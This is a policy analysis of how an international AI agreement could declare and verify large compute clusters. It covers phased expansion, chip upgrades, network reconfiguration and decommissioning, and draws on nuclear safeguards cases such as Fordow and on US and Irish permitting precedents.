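| Network taps, which copy data passing between chips | While technicians lay the cables | Possible, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
| Sensors, such as power meters | While electricians install the power distribution | Possible, but may interrupt the supply |

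Baker and colleagues specify which equipment operators can add to existing clusters. The cheapest times to add equipment are inferred from how data centers are built, supported by experience at nuclear plants. At Tokai, an older Japanese reprocessing plant, Ehinger and Johnson found that adding data lines after construction was nearly impossible. The newer Rokkasho plant has more than 50 measurement or monitoring systems and about 70 cameras. Inspectors shared many of the measurement systems with the Japanese authorities. Most of the shared systems originally had little protection against data tampering, and adding it later significantly increased their total cost.

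Data halls are easier to modify than a radioactive plant, but stopping a running cluster is expensive. At the chip price and four-year working life used earlier, Hall 1's chips lose about $3 million in value each week. If the hall had to shut down for a week while technicians installed network taps, that much would be wasted. Technicians could install the taps during construction with little or no delay.

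A developer could reasonably object to installing devices that nobody has finished designing. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technologies they describe do not exist yet or still need rigorous testing. A rule could start by requiring only the parts hardest to add later: empty conduit, mounting brackets, accessible points on the main cables, and a room with power for the inspectors' computers. The IAEA already expects states to help with conduit and brackets at nuclear plants.

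Some developers might do this before any agreement exists. The nuclear industry has a voluntary practice called *safeguards by design*, in which developers discuss inspection needs while a plant is still being designed. Whitlock (2024) stresses that this adds no new legal duties. An AI developer that expected regulation might find the extra conduit worth its small cost, although a developer rushing to finish a hall would have little reason to spend time on it.

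### Commercial and military secrets

A cluster filing contains information its owner has good reasons to protect. Competitors could learn from chip orders how much computing a company will have and when. Network layouts may contain valuable engineering work, and site plans could help an attacker. Harack and colleagues call this the "transparency-security tradeoff", because the openness needed to show compliance may make a state less secure. They consider it the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

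One response is to limit what inspectors can see and do. The IAEA's model agreement requires visits to be arranged so that they protect industrial secrets. It also lets a state reject individual inspectors, although repeated refusals can be referred to the IAEA's Board. State officials may accompany inspectors, provided this does not delay the inspectors. An AI agreement could also bar inspectors from connecting equipment to the operator's network or viewing the operator's screens. If inspectors need to confirm a sensitive component without seeing it, they may be able to test it indirectly or examine the equipment around it, as inspectors did at Rokkasho.

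It is easiest to keep inspectors away from sensitive material during construction, because the models, data and code that companies most want to protect are usually not in the hall yet. This is a strong reason to do as much checking as possible before the cluster runs its first job. But an inspector would still learn the layout and could plant a listening device. If the operator covers too much of the equipment, the visit stops being useful, since a covered rack could hold any kind of chip.

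Sealed filings would keep the most sensitive documents out of the inspectorate's offices. At Rokkasho, such documents stayed at the plant under both IAEA and state seals, so neither side could open them unnoticed. But if the state expels the inspectors, they lose access to the documents. The inspectorate could partly solve this by keeping a cryptographic fingerprint of each document, which is a short code calculated from its contents. It could later use the code to confirm that the operator had not changed the document. The code would not show that the document was accurate, and it would be useless if the state never produced the document.

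States could also disclose only totals, such as the number of chips and the power supply for each hall. Inspectors could compare these with suppliers' records and meter readings without learning the layout. But a hall with 20,000 chips could contain one large cluster or ten separate ones of 2,000, so totals alone would not be enough to check a rule that depends on how chips are connected. A military may also regard even the number of chips as secret.

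Technical methods might eventually reduce how much people need to see. Harack and colleagues propose a data center that both sides have verified and trust, where software could check confidential information and reveal only the result. They think such a system, combined with verification hardware in ordinary data centers, could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues are also optimistic about the long term, but expect that operators could evade hardware-based checks until researchers make substantial progress. In the meantime, states would have to rely mainly on people, including inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. For a military cluster, that may mean accepting either foreign visitors or a declaration that other states cannot fully check.

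## Expansion in phases and sites divided below the threshold

After checking a finished hall, inspectors will often find the next one under construction. If a rule counts each phase separately, a large site can grow without any phase reaching the threshold. The rule has to specify which chips count together and over what period.

### What to add together

This example uses an invented campus and a threshold of 15,000 H100-equivalents. In month 0, a landowner publishes a plan for three halls of 6,000 H100s each and sells the plots to three companies. Company A approves its hall in month 0, Company B in month 15 and Company C in month 30. Each hall opens fully equipped 12 months after approval. In month 48, Company A replaces its chips with newer ones that have three times the capacity, using the same racks and the same 8.4 MW of power.

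| What counts together | The three phases | Company A's new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Each building | Never declarable, 6,000 at most | Declarable, 18,000 in one hall |
| Each owner | Never declarable, 6,000 at most | Declarable, 18,000 for Company A |
| Chips installed on the campus | Declarable at phase 3, month 42 | Already declared, rises to 30,000 |
| Campus plans within two years | Never declarable, 12,000 at most | Declarable only if new chips count as an addition |
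| Campus plans within three years | Declarable at phase 1, month 0 | Already declared, rises to 30,000 |

Counting by building is the easiest method to check, but a developer can stay below the threshold by putting up several small halls instead of one large one.

Counting by owner adds up a company's halls wherever they are, so it would catch one company with 6,000 H100s in each of three cities, which a campus rule would miss. It fails here because each company owns only one hall. It would also miss an AI developer that rented all three halls and so had 18,000 H100-equivalents without owning a chip. An owner rule should therefore cover leases and service contracts as well.

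Counting by campus works regardless of who owns the halls, but the filing comes late, in month 42, when two halls with 12,000 H100-equivalents have already been running together for 15 months. A campus count can also overstate cluster size, because three tenants with separate networks do not have one cluster of 18,000. This matters little for a reporting rule, since the filer can explain that the networks are separate and inspectors can check. But a limit on cluster size should count only chips that can work together.

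Counting everything planned within a set period gives the earliest notice, provided the state knows the plan. If the companies had not disclosed the later phases, the three-year rule would have applied only when Company C approved its hall in month 30. A two-year period never covers more than two of the phases, and any developer can evade a fixed-period count by waiting. A drafter could combine a three-year count of plans, for early notice, with a campus total that has no time limit, to catch slow growth.

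Company A may be unable to calculate the campus total because it may know nothing about Company C's chips. The state makes the declaration, so it could require companies to report to it every hall above perhaps 1,000 H100-equivalents, then calculate the total itself.

*Article II* of the draft AI treaty counts chips together if they are "physically co-located", regardless of who owns them. It does not define the phrase, so it is unclear whether three unconnected halls on one campus would qualify.

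### How American air permits deal with splitting

American air-pollution regulators have faced the same problem for decades. A site that could emit more than a set amount each year needs a "major" permit, with stricter controls, before construction. A site below that threshold can get a "minor" permit faster. Data centers come under this system because of their generators, and their owners have good reason to stay below the threshold. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set out how officials should treat divided projects in *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2018).

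Officials first decide which equipment counts as a single source. The equipment must belong to the same industry group, stand on the same or adjacent land, and be under common control. They then decide which changes at that source count as one project. The EPA combines changes that are "substantially related", for example because one depends on another technically or economically. It presumes that changes approved three or more years apart are unrelated, but evidence of a phased investment plan can overturn that presumption. The EPA considered writing a more precise test into its regulations but found a clear cutoff too difficult to define.

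The treatment of phases would suit an AI agreement, because a published plan could link the three halls even if Company C waited until month 40. On the invented campus, though, officials would not reach the question of phases, because they normally count three independent companies as three sources.

The Maryland Department of the Environment applied these tests to an Amazon campus in Frederick County in its *Final Determination Concerning a Permit-to-Construct Application* (2026). The campus has 99 emergency generators, and Amazon accepted fuel limits that keep the campus's potential nitrogen oxide emissions at 24 tons a year, below the threshold of 25. Residents pointed to more Amazon buildings going up nearby and asked whether the company could "salami slice" the regulations. The department replied that it would examine each later application and, if it found that the new project was part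 of the first project, apply the stricter requirements to the combined total.

To decide whether two campuses are separate, Maryland considers whether they stand on individually leased parcels more than a quarter of a mile apart, whether the same entity controls the land between them, and whether they share any emitting equipment. An AI rule could use the same distance but look for shared substations or data cables instead of shared emitting equipment. A rule based on distance alone would treat remote halls joined by a network as separate sites. Since 2019, the EPA has interpreted "adjacent" to mean physical proximity alone, according to the law firm Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*.

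Virginia has used one permit for a group of buildings that was still growing. In June 2025 the Virginia Department of Environmental Quality (2025) replaced a 2023 permit with one that authorised generators for five Amazon buildings in Chantilly, two of which had no address yet. A filing for an AI cluster could cover planned halls in the same way, with the missing details added later.

The common control requirement was the main issue in North Carolina, where Amazon is building an AI campus with 21 buildings near Hamlet. Amazon will own the backup generators. Duke Energy, the local utility, will operate 57 more on Amazon's land for less than a year, until the grid connection is ready. The Southern Environmental Law Center argued that the companies had given Duke the temporary engines to avoid a major permit (Rives and Bennett 2026). Another opponent said that Amazon would pay for those engines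 and decide when they ran. Duke answered that Amazon had no control over operations that could affect Duke's compliance with its permit.

The state issued two separate permits on 28 August 2026. North Carolina Department of Environmental Quality's *NCDEQ’s Division of Air Quality requires additional monitoring, testing* (2026) explains that different companies control the engines and that the two sets serve different purposes at different times. The state also required Duke to use its engines only to power Amazon's facility, which tends to support the opponents' view that both sets are part of one project. The state's point about timing is stronger, because the temporary and backup engines will not normally run together. That point would not apply to three AI halls, which can all compute at once.

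The same dispute has arisen in Covington, Georgia, where a data center's developer wants a minor permit for 37 diesel generators and its energy supplier wants a separate minor permit for 33 gas generators (Rives 2026, *Air permits for data centers heated topic ahead of EPA rule revision*). Opponents want a single major permit.

An AI agreement that copied the whole American test would let developers avoid a declaration by bringing in a second company. The agreement could instead keep the tests for adjacent land and related phases, and use common control only as an additional reason to combine sites that are far apart. In doubtful cases, inspectors would need to see the contracts between the companies. The Southern Environmental Law Center wanted North Carolina to request the contract between Amazon and Duke for the same reason.

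### One hall out of eight in Ireland

Irish environmental law also forbids splitting a project, but the courts have looked at whether a part can function alone. *North Westmeath Turbine Action Group & Anor v an Bord Pleanála* explains that a wind farm and its grid connection are one project because the turbines would be useless without the connection.

Data halls are different, since the first can work without the second. Apple applied to build one hall at Athenry, in County Galway, under a masterplan for eight. The planned substation was large enough for all eight. Two residents argued that the planning board should have assessed the whole masterplan. In *Fitzpatrick v an Bord Pleanála* (2019), the Supreme Court of Ireland held that the board had to assess only the development Apple had applied for, but had to take account of later phases "as far as practically possible".

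According to The Irish Times' *Court to rule later on An Bord Pleanála's handling*, the Irish state argued that there was no splitting because each further hall would need its own environmental assessment. That argument works when every hall gets assessed. It would not work under a declaration rule with a threshold of 15,000, because neither a second nor a third hall of 6,000 would need a filing.

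The substation is the more useful precedent because a developer that pays for electrical equipment for eight halls gives inspectors evidence of what it hopes to build, even if it has approved only one. The developer may still change its plans. Apple had abandoned Athenry before the court ruled, as The Irish Times' *Supreme Court dismisses residents’ appeal over Apple’s Athenry data centre* reported. The filing should therefore list approved halls and possible later ones separately.

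### New chips in old racks

Company A triples its capacity by replacing chips, without any new building, substation or cooling plant. Satellite images would show no change, and metered power use could stay the same. The tripling is invented but plausible over two generations of chips. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus imply that B200s provide about 1.7 times as much capacity per kilowatt as H100s, and two improvements of that size would multiply capacity by about 2.9 at the same power.

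A rule that defines expansion as construction would miss capacity added without construction, so expansion should mean any increase in installed capacity. *Article II* adds up chip ratings, so faster chips automatically raise the total. American air permits also cover changes inside an existing plant, because the EPA defines a project as a physical change or a change in how the plant operates.

Because there is no building work to give early notice, the time limit for declaring should run from when the operator orders the chips. The operator should keep counting the old chips until it removes them. If all of Company A's new chips arrived before the old ones had gone, its hall would temporarily hold 24,000 H100-equivalents rather than 18,000.

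Under its air permit rules, the EPA lets an owner offset an increase in emissions with certain reductions elsewhere at the same site over a five-year period. Unlike emissions that have stopped, chips removed from a site can be used again in another building, so an AI rule should subtract them only after inspectors have confirmed where they went.

### MIRI's proposed limit on memory

A chip can also gain memory without becoming faster. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposed adding a memory limit to the treaty draft's definition of a covered cluster. The agreement would then cover a set of chips with either more computing capacity than 16 H100s, as before, or more than the 1,280 GB of accelerator memory that 16 H100s have. Accelerator memory is the fast memory attached to AI chips.

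MIRI worries that someone could train a large model on many small groups of chips, each below the registration threshold. The draft already covers such a network, but inspectors who found one small group might not be able to prove that it was part of a network. A memory limit reduces how many chips each group can contain. MIRI estimates that with this limit, an evader would need five times as many groups and would pay nearly twice as much, which would make the operation harder to hide. These estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried, and MIRI announced the change before publishing the full study.

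The new limit would mostly affect chips with a lot of memory for their speed. If a chip had the H100's speed but twice its memory, nine of them would require registration, instead of 17. For a threshold of 15,000 H100-equivalents, a drafter could scale the limit up to 1.2 million GB. An operator that replaced 10,000 H100s with 10,000 of these higher-memory chips would then have to declare the site, although its computing capacity had not changed.

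No definition of a cluster deals with customers who divide their work among large, properly declared sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this "compute structuring", by analogy with splitting up payments to avoid money-laundering checks. To detect it, a state would need reports on who uses the clusters as well as on the hardware.

### Reporting every addition or only large steps

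Once a site is on the register, the operator could report every addition or wait until capacity has grown by a set percentage. Suppose a site enters at 16,000 H100-equivalents and adds 1,000 a month for 44 months, reaching 60,000. Under a step rule, the operator files whenever capacity exceeds the last figure it filed by at least the chosen step, either 10% or 25%.

| Rule | Filings after the first | Growth unreported at the end |
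|---|---|---|
| Every addition | 44 | None |
| Steps of 10% | 12 | 1,000 |
| Steps of 25% | 5 | 10,000 |

Reporting every addition keeps the register exact, but inspectors would receive many small corrections and might miss the important ones. With 25% steps, the unreported growth at the end equals two-thirds of the registration threshold. Steps of 10% seem the better compromise. They would require roughly one filing every four months, and the annual update would cover the remaining growth.

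The rule must compare each month's figure with the last one filed. If it compared each month with the previous one, the first addition would be a rise of 6.25% and every later one would be a smaller percentage, so the site could nearly quadruple without a filing.

A percentage trigger also lets the largest sites add too much without filing. Epoch AI estimates Colossus 2 at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, so a 10% expansion would add 110,000, more than seven times the threshold. The EPA avoids this problem by defining a "significant" increase as a fixed amount for each pollutant. An AI rule could require a filing for any expansion of 10% or 15,000 H100-equivalents, whichever is smaller.

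The choice of percentage may hardly matter for sites that grow in large jumps. After its first 25,000 H100-equivalents, the original Colossus grew in three jumps, each well above 25%, so either step rule would have produced the same three filings.

Another approach would follow Maryland's permit, which lets Amazon operate within a site-wide emissions limit but requires a new or modified permit to go above it. An operator could declare a ceiling of 60,000 at the start and file again only before exceeding it. This would require the fewest filings, but operators would be tempted to declare a ceiling far above their plans.

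### A lower threshold for leaving the register

A site close to the threshold can cross it repeatedly for ordinary reasons, such as sending faulty servers away for repair. Suppose its installed capacity over five quarters is 15,300, 14,800, 15,200, 14,700 and 15,400 H100-equivalents. With a single threshold of 15,000, the site would join the register, then leave and rejoin it twice. Inspectors could lose their right to visit each time it left. An operator could also cause this deliberately by removing a few hundred chips before an inspection.

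If the site had to fall below 12,000 H100s to leave the register, it would stay on it throughout. The operator would have to remove more than 3,300 of its original 15,300 H100s, far more than routine repairs would explain. A waiting period adds protection. The American proposal of 2024 relied only on time, through seven quarterly confirmations.

Frederick County's air-quality rules contain a similar asymmetry. The county got its 25-ton threshold when its ozone pollution was rated "severe". The rating has since improved to "moderate", which usually carries a 100-ton threshold, but federal rules against backsliding keep the county's at 25. These rules are meant to protect the improvement in air quality, not to prevent repeated crossings of the threshold, but they also make current obligations depend on the county's past rating.

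An operator whose site has shrunk to 13,000 H100-equivalents could complain that it must file when a neighbour of the same size, which has never exceeded 15,000, does not. The difference is reasonable as long as the first site keeps the racks, power and cooling it had when it was larger, because it could return to its old size within weeks of a chip delivery.

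## Network changes that enlarge a cluster without new chips

A company that connects two halls of 10,000 chips each can run one job on all 20,000 without buying any more. Installed capacity stays the same, so a rule that counts only chips would not require a new filing. Connecting the halls is a *reconfiguration*, a change to how installed chips are connected or used that alters what the cluster can do.

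At its tested rate, one hall of the model site would take about 84 days to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. All four finished halls could complete it in about 21 days if they worked as one cluster and the links between them caused no slowdown. As four separate clusters, they could perform the same total number of operations, but no single job could use more than one hall.

### How operators join chips

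In a common form of training, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different data. The groups then exchange the changes they have calculated for the model, called updates, so that the copies stay identical. A slow exchange leaves chips idle, so the network limits how many chips can usefully share a job.

Technicians join halls on one site by running fibre through the ducts and adding switches. A three-layer network of 64-port switches can connect at most 65,536 chips, which is too few for all four halls of the model site, so the operator would need a fourth layer, larger switches or slower links between the halls. But if the halls already share switches and only software settings separate them, an administrator can join them without buying anything.

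Companies also connect distant sites. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centers. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated fibre network linking its Fairwater site in Wisconsin to a new site in Atlanta, about 1,100 km away, so that both could work on the same job.

Optical circuit switches make connections even easier to change. They use tiny movable mirrors to steer light from one fibre into another. In Google's fourth-generation TPU system, which uses the company's own AI chips, 48 of these switches join 64 blocks of 64 chips into a machine of up to 4,096. Software can reconnect the blocks in milliseconds, for example to bypass a faulty one. The same hardware could be one cluster of 4,096 chips in the morning and eight clusters of 512 in the afternoon.

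### How much link speed matters

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, produces about 2 terabytes of updates, or 16 trillion bits. The time to send them is:

transfer time = 16 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits ÷ link speed in bits per second

The table applies this to two sites that compute for 10 seconds per training step, an invented figure. The last two columns show the share of time the chips spend computing.

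| Link between the sites | Time to send 2 terabytes | Exchange after every step | Exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Gbit/s | 640 seconds | 1.5% | 89% |
| 300 Gbit/s | 53 seconds | 16% | 99% |
| 10 Tbit/s | 1.6 seconds | 86% | Almost 100% |

The calculation assumes that each site sends one full set of updates, that the line carries data in both directions at once, and that nothing else uses it. It ignores compression and transmission overhead. It also assumes that all computing stops during the exchange, whereas real systems often compute and exchange updates at the same time. Distance adds little delay, since light crosses 1,100 km of fibre in about 5 milliseconds.

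A 25 Gbit/s link is almost useless if the sites exchange updates after every step, but nearly as good as a link 400 times faster if they exchange them every 500 steps. Researchers at Google DeepMind described such a method, called DiLoCo, in 2023. In 2024, Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a model of 10 billion parameters on machines on three continents. That model was much smaller than the one in the table, and the copies of a model diverge between exchanges, so a run may need more computing to reach the same quality. Still, a drafter can't assume that a slow link prevents sites from training together.

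### Two network criteria compared

Under the MIRI treaty draft, chips count as a networked cluster if they are co-located, work on the same jobs or have fast links. Article II defines fast links as those with more than 25 Gbit/s of total bandwidth between machines.

The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal defined a cluster by link speed alone, with a threshold of 300 Gbit/s. President Biden's 2023 order had set an interim threshold of 100 Gbit/s and also required the machines to be in a single data center. Both texts counted machines that were "transitively" connected, so if A has a fast link to B and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster.

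| Arrangement | MIRI draft | American proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Two halls in one building, no cable between them | One cluster | Two clusters |
| Two halls joined by 400 Gbit/s links | One cluster | One cluster |
| Two halls joined by a hundred 200 Gbit/s links | One cluster | Unclear |
| Two distant sites with one 100 Gbit/s line | One cluster | Two clusters |
| Two distant sites sharing a job over 10 Gbit/s | One cluster | Two clusters |

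The third row is unclear because the American proposal does not specify whether 300 Gbit/s applies to each link or to all of them together. Large H100 clusters commonly give each chip a 400 Gbit/s port, so they meet the definition. If the limit applies to each link, an operator could stay outside the definition by using 200 Gbit/s ports and still have 1.6 Tbit/s leaving every eight-chip server.

MIRI's figure has the opposite weakness, because it is a total of the bandwidth between machines, and three ordinary 10 Gbit/s links exceed it. This matters little at a threshold of 16 H100s, since the draft is meant to cover nearly every serious collection of chips. But at a threshold of 15,000, two unrelated data centers with 8,000 H100s each might count as one cluster only because both have fast internet connections.

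Of these criteria, only the draft's joint-work test covers the last row of the table. It is also the hardest to check, because it depends on what the operator runs rather than on equipment inspectors can see.

### The undeclared change at Fordow in January 2023

The closest nuclear parallel is Fordow, an enrichment plant that Iran declared in 2009 while it was under construction. By late 2022 the plant had two cascades, each with 166 IR-6 centrifuges, which are more advanced than the IR-1. One cascade had modified pipework that made its configuration easier to change.

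On 20 November 2022, according to the IAEA, Iran filed an updated design information questionnaire describing a new mode that would interconnect the two cascades, which had until then worked separately. They would take in uranium enriched up to 5% and produce uranium enriched up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Two days later the IAEA found the new mode already running. It reminded Iran to report changes early enough for inspectors to adjust their methods, and on 25 November it said it would inspect the plant more often.

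Iran made the next change without notice, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (1 February 2023). It changed the connection between the cascades on 16 January 2023, after an unannounced inspection earlier that day. Another unannounced inspection on 21 January found them connected in a way "substantially different" from the declared mode.

The declared feed, the declared product and the centrifuges were the same as before. According to a later report under the same title, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (28 February 2023), the difference was that the 60% product now came from the cascade with modified pipework instead of the one with ordinary pipework.

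On 23 January the IAEA wrote to Iran that failing to declare the change in advance was inconsistent with Article 45 of Iran's safeguards agreement. Two days later Iran supplied an updated questionnaire, and inspectors checked the plant against it. The February report mentions an update dated 25 February. This was probably a further revision, since the IAEA had already described the January update in its report of 1 February.

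The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation called the report "incorrect" and said the inspector had found out that "they had made a mistake", according to the Crisis Group, a research organisation that studies conflicts. The foreign ministry argued that there was nothing new to report because the November questionnaire had specified all the modes of enrichment. World Nuclear News' *Four nations call on Iran to comply with its obligations* reports that reply and a statement by France, Germany, Britain and the United States that rejected "Iranian claims that this action was carried out in error" as inadequate.

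These explanations are hard to reconcile. If the November filing covered the new connection, Iran had made no error. If the inspector was mistaken, it is odd that Iran gave the IAEA a date for the switch and then a revised questionnaire. The foreign ministry's argument is the most serious, because it depends on how much detail a declared "mode" must contain. Iran's questionnaire is not public, so outsiders cannot compare its wording with what the inspectors saw.

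The timing also troubled France, Germany and Britain. Their statement to the IAEA's Board, the UK government's *Non-Proliferation Treaty safeguards agreement with Iran* (2023), called it "all the more concerning" that Iran had made the change immediately after an inspection. The timing is suspicious, but it does not prove that Iran meant to hide the new arrangement, which was still in place when the inspectors came back.

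On 22 January inspectors took samples at the plant's product sampling point and found particles enriched up to 83.7%. Iran said that "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred when it started 60% production in November or while it was replacing a feed cylinder. On 26 February inspectors sampled the cylinder that had been collecting the product since November and measured no more than 60%. Iran was therefore probably not accumulating uranium enriched above 60% there, although material from a brief rise in enrichment would have been diluted in the cylinder. The samples do not show whether the new connection caused the particles.

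Iran did not have to undo the change, and the cascades were still running in the new way on 28 February. But Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said that Iran had agreed to 50% more inspections at Fordow, and an Iranian spokesman confirmed an increase (Davenport, 2023, *Iran Agrees to Increase Nuclear Transparency*). The two disagreed over whether Iran had also agreed to put back monitoring equipment it had disconnected in 2022. In its 4 March report, the IAEA still called the undeclared change contrary to Iran's obligations.

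The IAEA presented the episode as evidence that it could detect changes in time, and five days was quick. At Fordow's average production rate that winter, Iran would have made a little over 1 kg of 60% enriched material (as uranium hexafluoride) in five days. The same delay would be more serious at an AI site. Hall 1 of the model site could perform 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in five days, six times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for a training run.

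Frequent surprise visits worked at Fordow because the connection was still in place for inspectors to find. The IAEA can make such visits at two hours' notice, but an operator with optical switches could restore a cluster's declared connections before the inspectors arrived.

### Existing rules on modifications

The IAEA told Iran that it had to declare any change to the plant's design or operating modes before making it. American and British rules for domestic nuclear plants are less strict about small changes.

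| Rule | Notice before the change | Report after the change |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA's position on Iran | Any change to design or operating mode | Not sufficient |
| United States | 180 days for changes of a type listed in the licence | Other relevant changes, with the first inventory change report after completion |
| United Kingdom, since July 2026 | At the decision, and 200 days before work starts, for a change in the type of facility | Other design changes, within 23 days |

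FindLaw (2025) reproduces the American rule for plants covered by the country's agreement with the IAEA. Each plant's licence conditions list the changes that need early notice, so the regulator can adapt the list to the equipment. The regulator can also approve a shorter notice period in an emergency or other unforeseen situation. An AI agreement could copy both features. It could use a separate list for each site because a new fibre duct may be routine at one site but double the size of the cluster at another.

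The UK government's draft *The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) would have required early filings when a change altered a facility's purpose, type, category of nuclear material, design capacity or maximum inventory. Operators asked what "repurposing" meant, and some worried that failing to file would be an offence. In the government's April 2026 response, *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019 and the Nuclear Safeguards (Fees) Regulations* (2026), ministers narrowed the term to a change in the type of facility, such as a fuel fabrication plant becoming a store.

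*New guidance helps operators meet updated nuclear safeguards duties* (2026), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), confirms that regulations adopting the narrower version took effect in July. An operator that changes a facility's type must now file preliminary design information as soon as it decides to do so, and the final design at least 200 days before the work starts. According to ONR's *Technical Assessment Guide Safeguards*, the operator must also file a description of the facility as built at least 200 days before nuclear material first arrives.

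For other changes, Britain has to inform the IAEA within 30 days, and operators used to have all 30 days to tell ONR. The government first proposed cutting this to 15, but operators said they needed time for internal approvals. The final rule gives them 23 days, which leaves ONR a week to check the filing. An AI agreement that sets a deadline for states would also have to leave time for a national authority to review what companies send it.

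In the House of Lords debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), one peer asked whether 200 days' notice could slow the introduction of small reactors, and the minister did not believe it would. The same notice period would probably delay new AI clusters, since xAI says it built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days.

A report of a change like the one at Fordow could therefore be late under Iran's rules but on time under Britain's. Reconnecting two cascades does not change the type of facility, so a British operator would normally have 23 days after the change to report it. Britain's legal position differs from Iran's because it is a recognised nuclear-weapon state with a voluntary agreement, but inspectors face much the same practical problem.

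The British test would also miss most AI reconfigurations, because two joined halls are still an AI cluster, only a larger one. The draft's reference to design capacity, which the government dropped, would be more useful for an AI rule if "capacity" meant the most computing that a single job could use.

### Possible connections or actual ones

A filing could describe only the connections in use, or every connection that the installed equipment allows. One argument for describing only the connections in use is that it is more accurate, since a limit on cluster size would be unfair to separate tenants if it counted a link that none of them wanted. Describing every possible connection would also disclose more of the network's design.

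But actual connections can change too often for anyone to declare them in advance. If an operator used optical switches to rearrange a hall's connections for 40 jobs a day, it would make 14,600 filings a year, and most would be out of date before an inspector opened them. The operator could also present a harmless arrangement during every inspection.

Possible connections change only when technicians install something, so they are better suited to a declaration. A workable definition of a cluster might be the largest set of chips on which the operator could run one job within seven days, using equipment already installed. Two halls that share switches would count as one cluster even if software settings separated them. The filing should list the groups of chips that can be joined, the switches that join them and the speed of each link. A general statement that the site "may operate as one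 or more clusters" would lead to the same dispute as Iran's declared modes.

This definition needs a limit for distant sites, because almost any two data centers can exchange data over the internet. A drafter could count possible connections within a site and over dedicated lines between sites, and count other distant sites only if they actually run a job together. The day counts below are illustrative.

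| Change | Filing |
|---|---|
| Rearranging jobs within the declared maximum | None, but the operator keeps a log |
| Replacing a failed cable or switch with an equivalent | None, but the operator keeps a log |
| Changing software settings to join halls already declared as one possible cluster | None, but the operator keeps a log |
| Adding fibre or switches that raise the maximum | 30 days before first use |
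| Opening a dedicated line between two sites | At the contract, and again 30 days before first use |
| Starting a joint job between sites with no dedicated line | 14 days before the job |
| Making an emergency connection that raises the maximum | Within 3 days after the change |

The filing for a dedicated line between two sites may be the first that inspectors receive about either site. For example, two sites with 9,000 H100s each would both be below a threshold of 15,000, but once connected they would have 18,000 together. The owner should then supply full details of both sites. A telecoms company will usually have a record of the order for the line, so inspectors have a source besides the owner.

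An operator that thinks its declared maximum is too high could ask inspectors to seal the unused fibre ports between halls. The filing would then exclude that connection, and a broken seal at the next visit would show that someone might have used it. Seals would not reveal changes to settings or to optical switches already in service. For those, inspectors would depend on the operator's log unless they had independent equipment, such as the network taps that Baker and colleagues propose for comparing traffic between chips with the declared work.

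Joint jobs over ordinary lines would be harder to detect. In the earlier example, two sites that exchanged 2 terabytes every 500 steps over a 25 Gbit/s link would each send less than 3 Gbit/s on average, which might not stand out among a large data center's other traffic. The exchanges would come at regular intervals, but an operator could encrypt them and spread them out. Inspectors might learn more from whistleblowers or from interviews with the engineers who run the jobs. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programs relatively simple to set up, but are uncertain how effective they would be.

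## Idle, dismantled and relocated clusters

An operator that stops using a cluster will want to stop reporting on it, but an idle cluster still has all its chips. If the operator removes them, the hall can take new chips and the old ones can work somewhere else. A rule therefore needs separate conditions for ending reporting on the hall and on the chips.

### How quickly a stopped cluster could run again

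| What the owner does | What stays on site | Estimated time to restart |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary shutdown | Everything, including staff | Hours or days |
| Closure with equipment in place | Chips, network, cooling and substation | Days to weeks, longer if the power contract has ended |
| Removal of the chips | Hall, cooling and substation | About three weeks after new racks arrive |
| Conversion of the building | Mainly the shell | About five months, plus any wait for power |

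The first two estimates are rough guesses. The third is based on the 19 days NVIDIA gives for Colossus, and the fourth on Epoch AI's default of 150 days for fitting out a finished shell. A hall converted for ordinary servers might keep much of its power and cooling, so its owner could convert it back sooner.

A cluster should stay on the register in the first two cases, because its installed capacity has not changed. Inspectors could visit less often if they had a reliable way to confirm that it was off. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is an earlier version of the MIRI text. It would require states to power off AI hardware whose use inspectors cannot adequately verify. Inspectors or approved equipment would then continually check that the hardware stayed off.

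A power meter for the whole hall would not be enough to confirm that a cluster is idle. Seventeen H100s, one more than the MIRI threshold, draw about 24 kW, which is less than 0.1% of the 28 MW supply to one hall of the model site. Power use by pumps and lighting could easily mask that draw. Seals on the circuit breakers for each row of racks would be more reliable.

### Closed-down and decommissioned nuclear plants

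The IAEA's safeguards glossary distinguishes three stages after a nuclear plant stops:

- A *shut-down* facility is not operating but still contains nuclear material and "could be restarted in a short time". The term covers both a pause for maintenance and a permanent stop.
- A *closed-down* facility has stopped permanently and no longer holds nuclear material, but the IAEA has not yet determined that it is decommissioned.
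- A facility is *decommissioned for safeguards purposes* when the IAEA has determined that operations have ended permanently, the nuclear material has gone, and the operator has removed or disabled the structures and equipment essential for using the plant.

A state cannot end inspections by announcing that a plant has permanently shut down. Wagman's *Applying Nuclear Safeguards During Decommissioning* reports that more than 200 nuclear facilities had permanently stopped operating by March 2023. At a reactor, the operator first sends the spent fuel to another site, typically under extra surveillance. It then dismantles the essential equipment, leaving the reactor core until last, and the state files a final update of the design information. The IAEA ends its routine visits only after confirming that the nuclear material is gone and the essential equipment is gone or unusable.

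On 23 September 2009 the IAEA visited the Uranium Chemical Laboratory at Isfahan in Iran and confirmed that it had been decommissioned. Iran had sent its letter about Fordow two days earlier, and the two sides could still agree on the laboratory's status while they disagreed about when Iran should have declared Fordow. The IAEA's report covers the visit in one sentence and does not describe what the inspectors examined.

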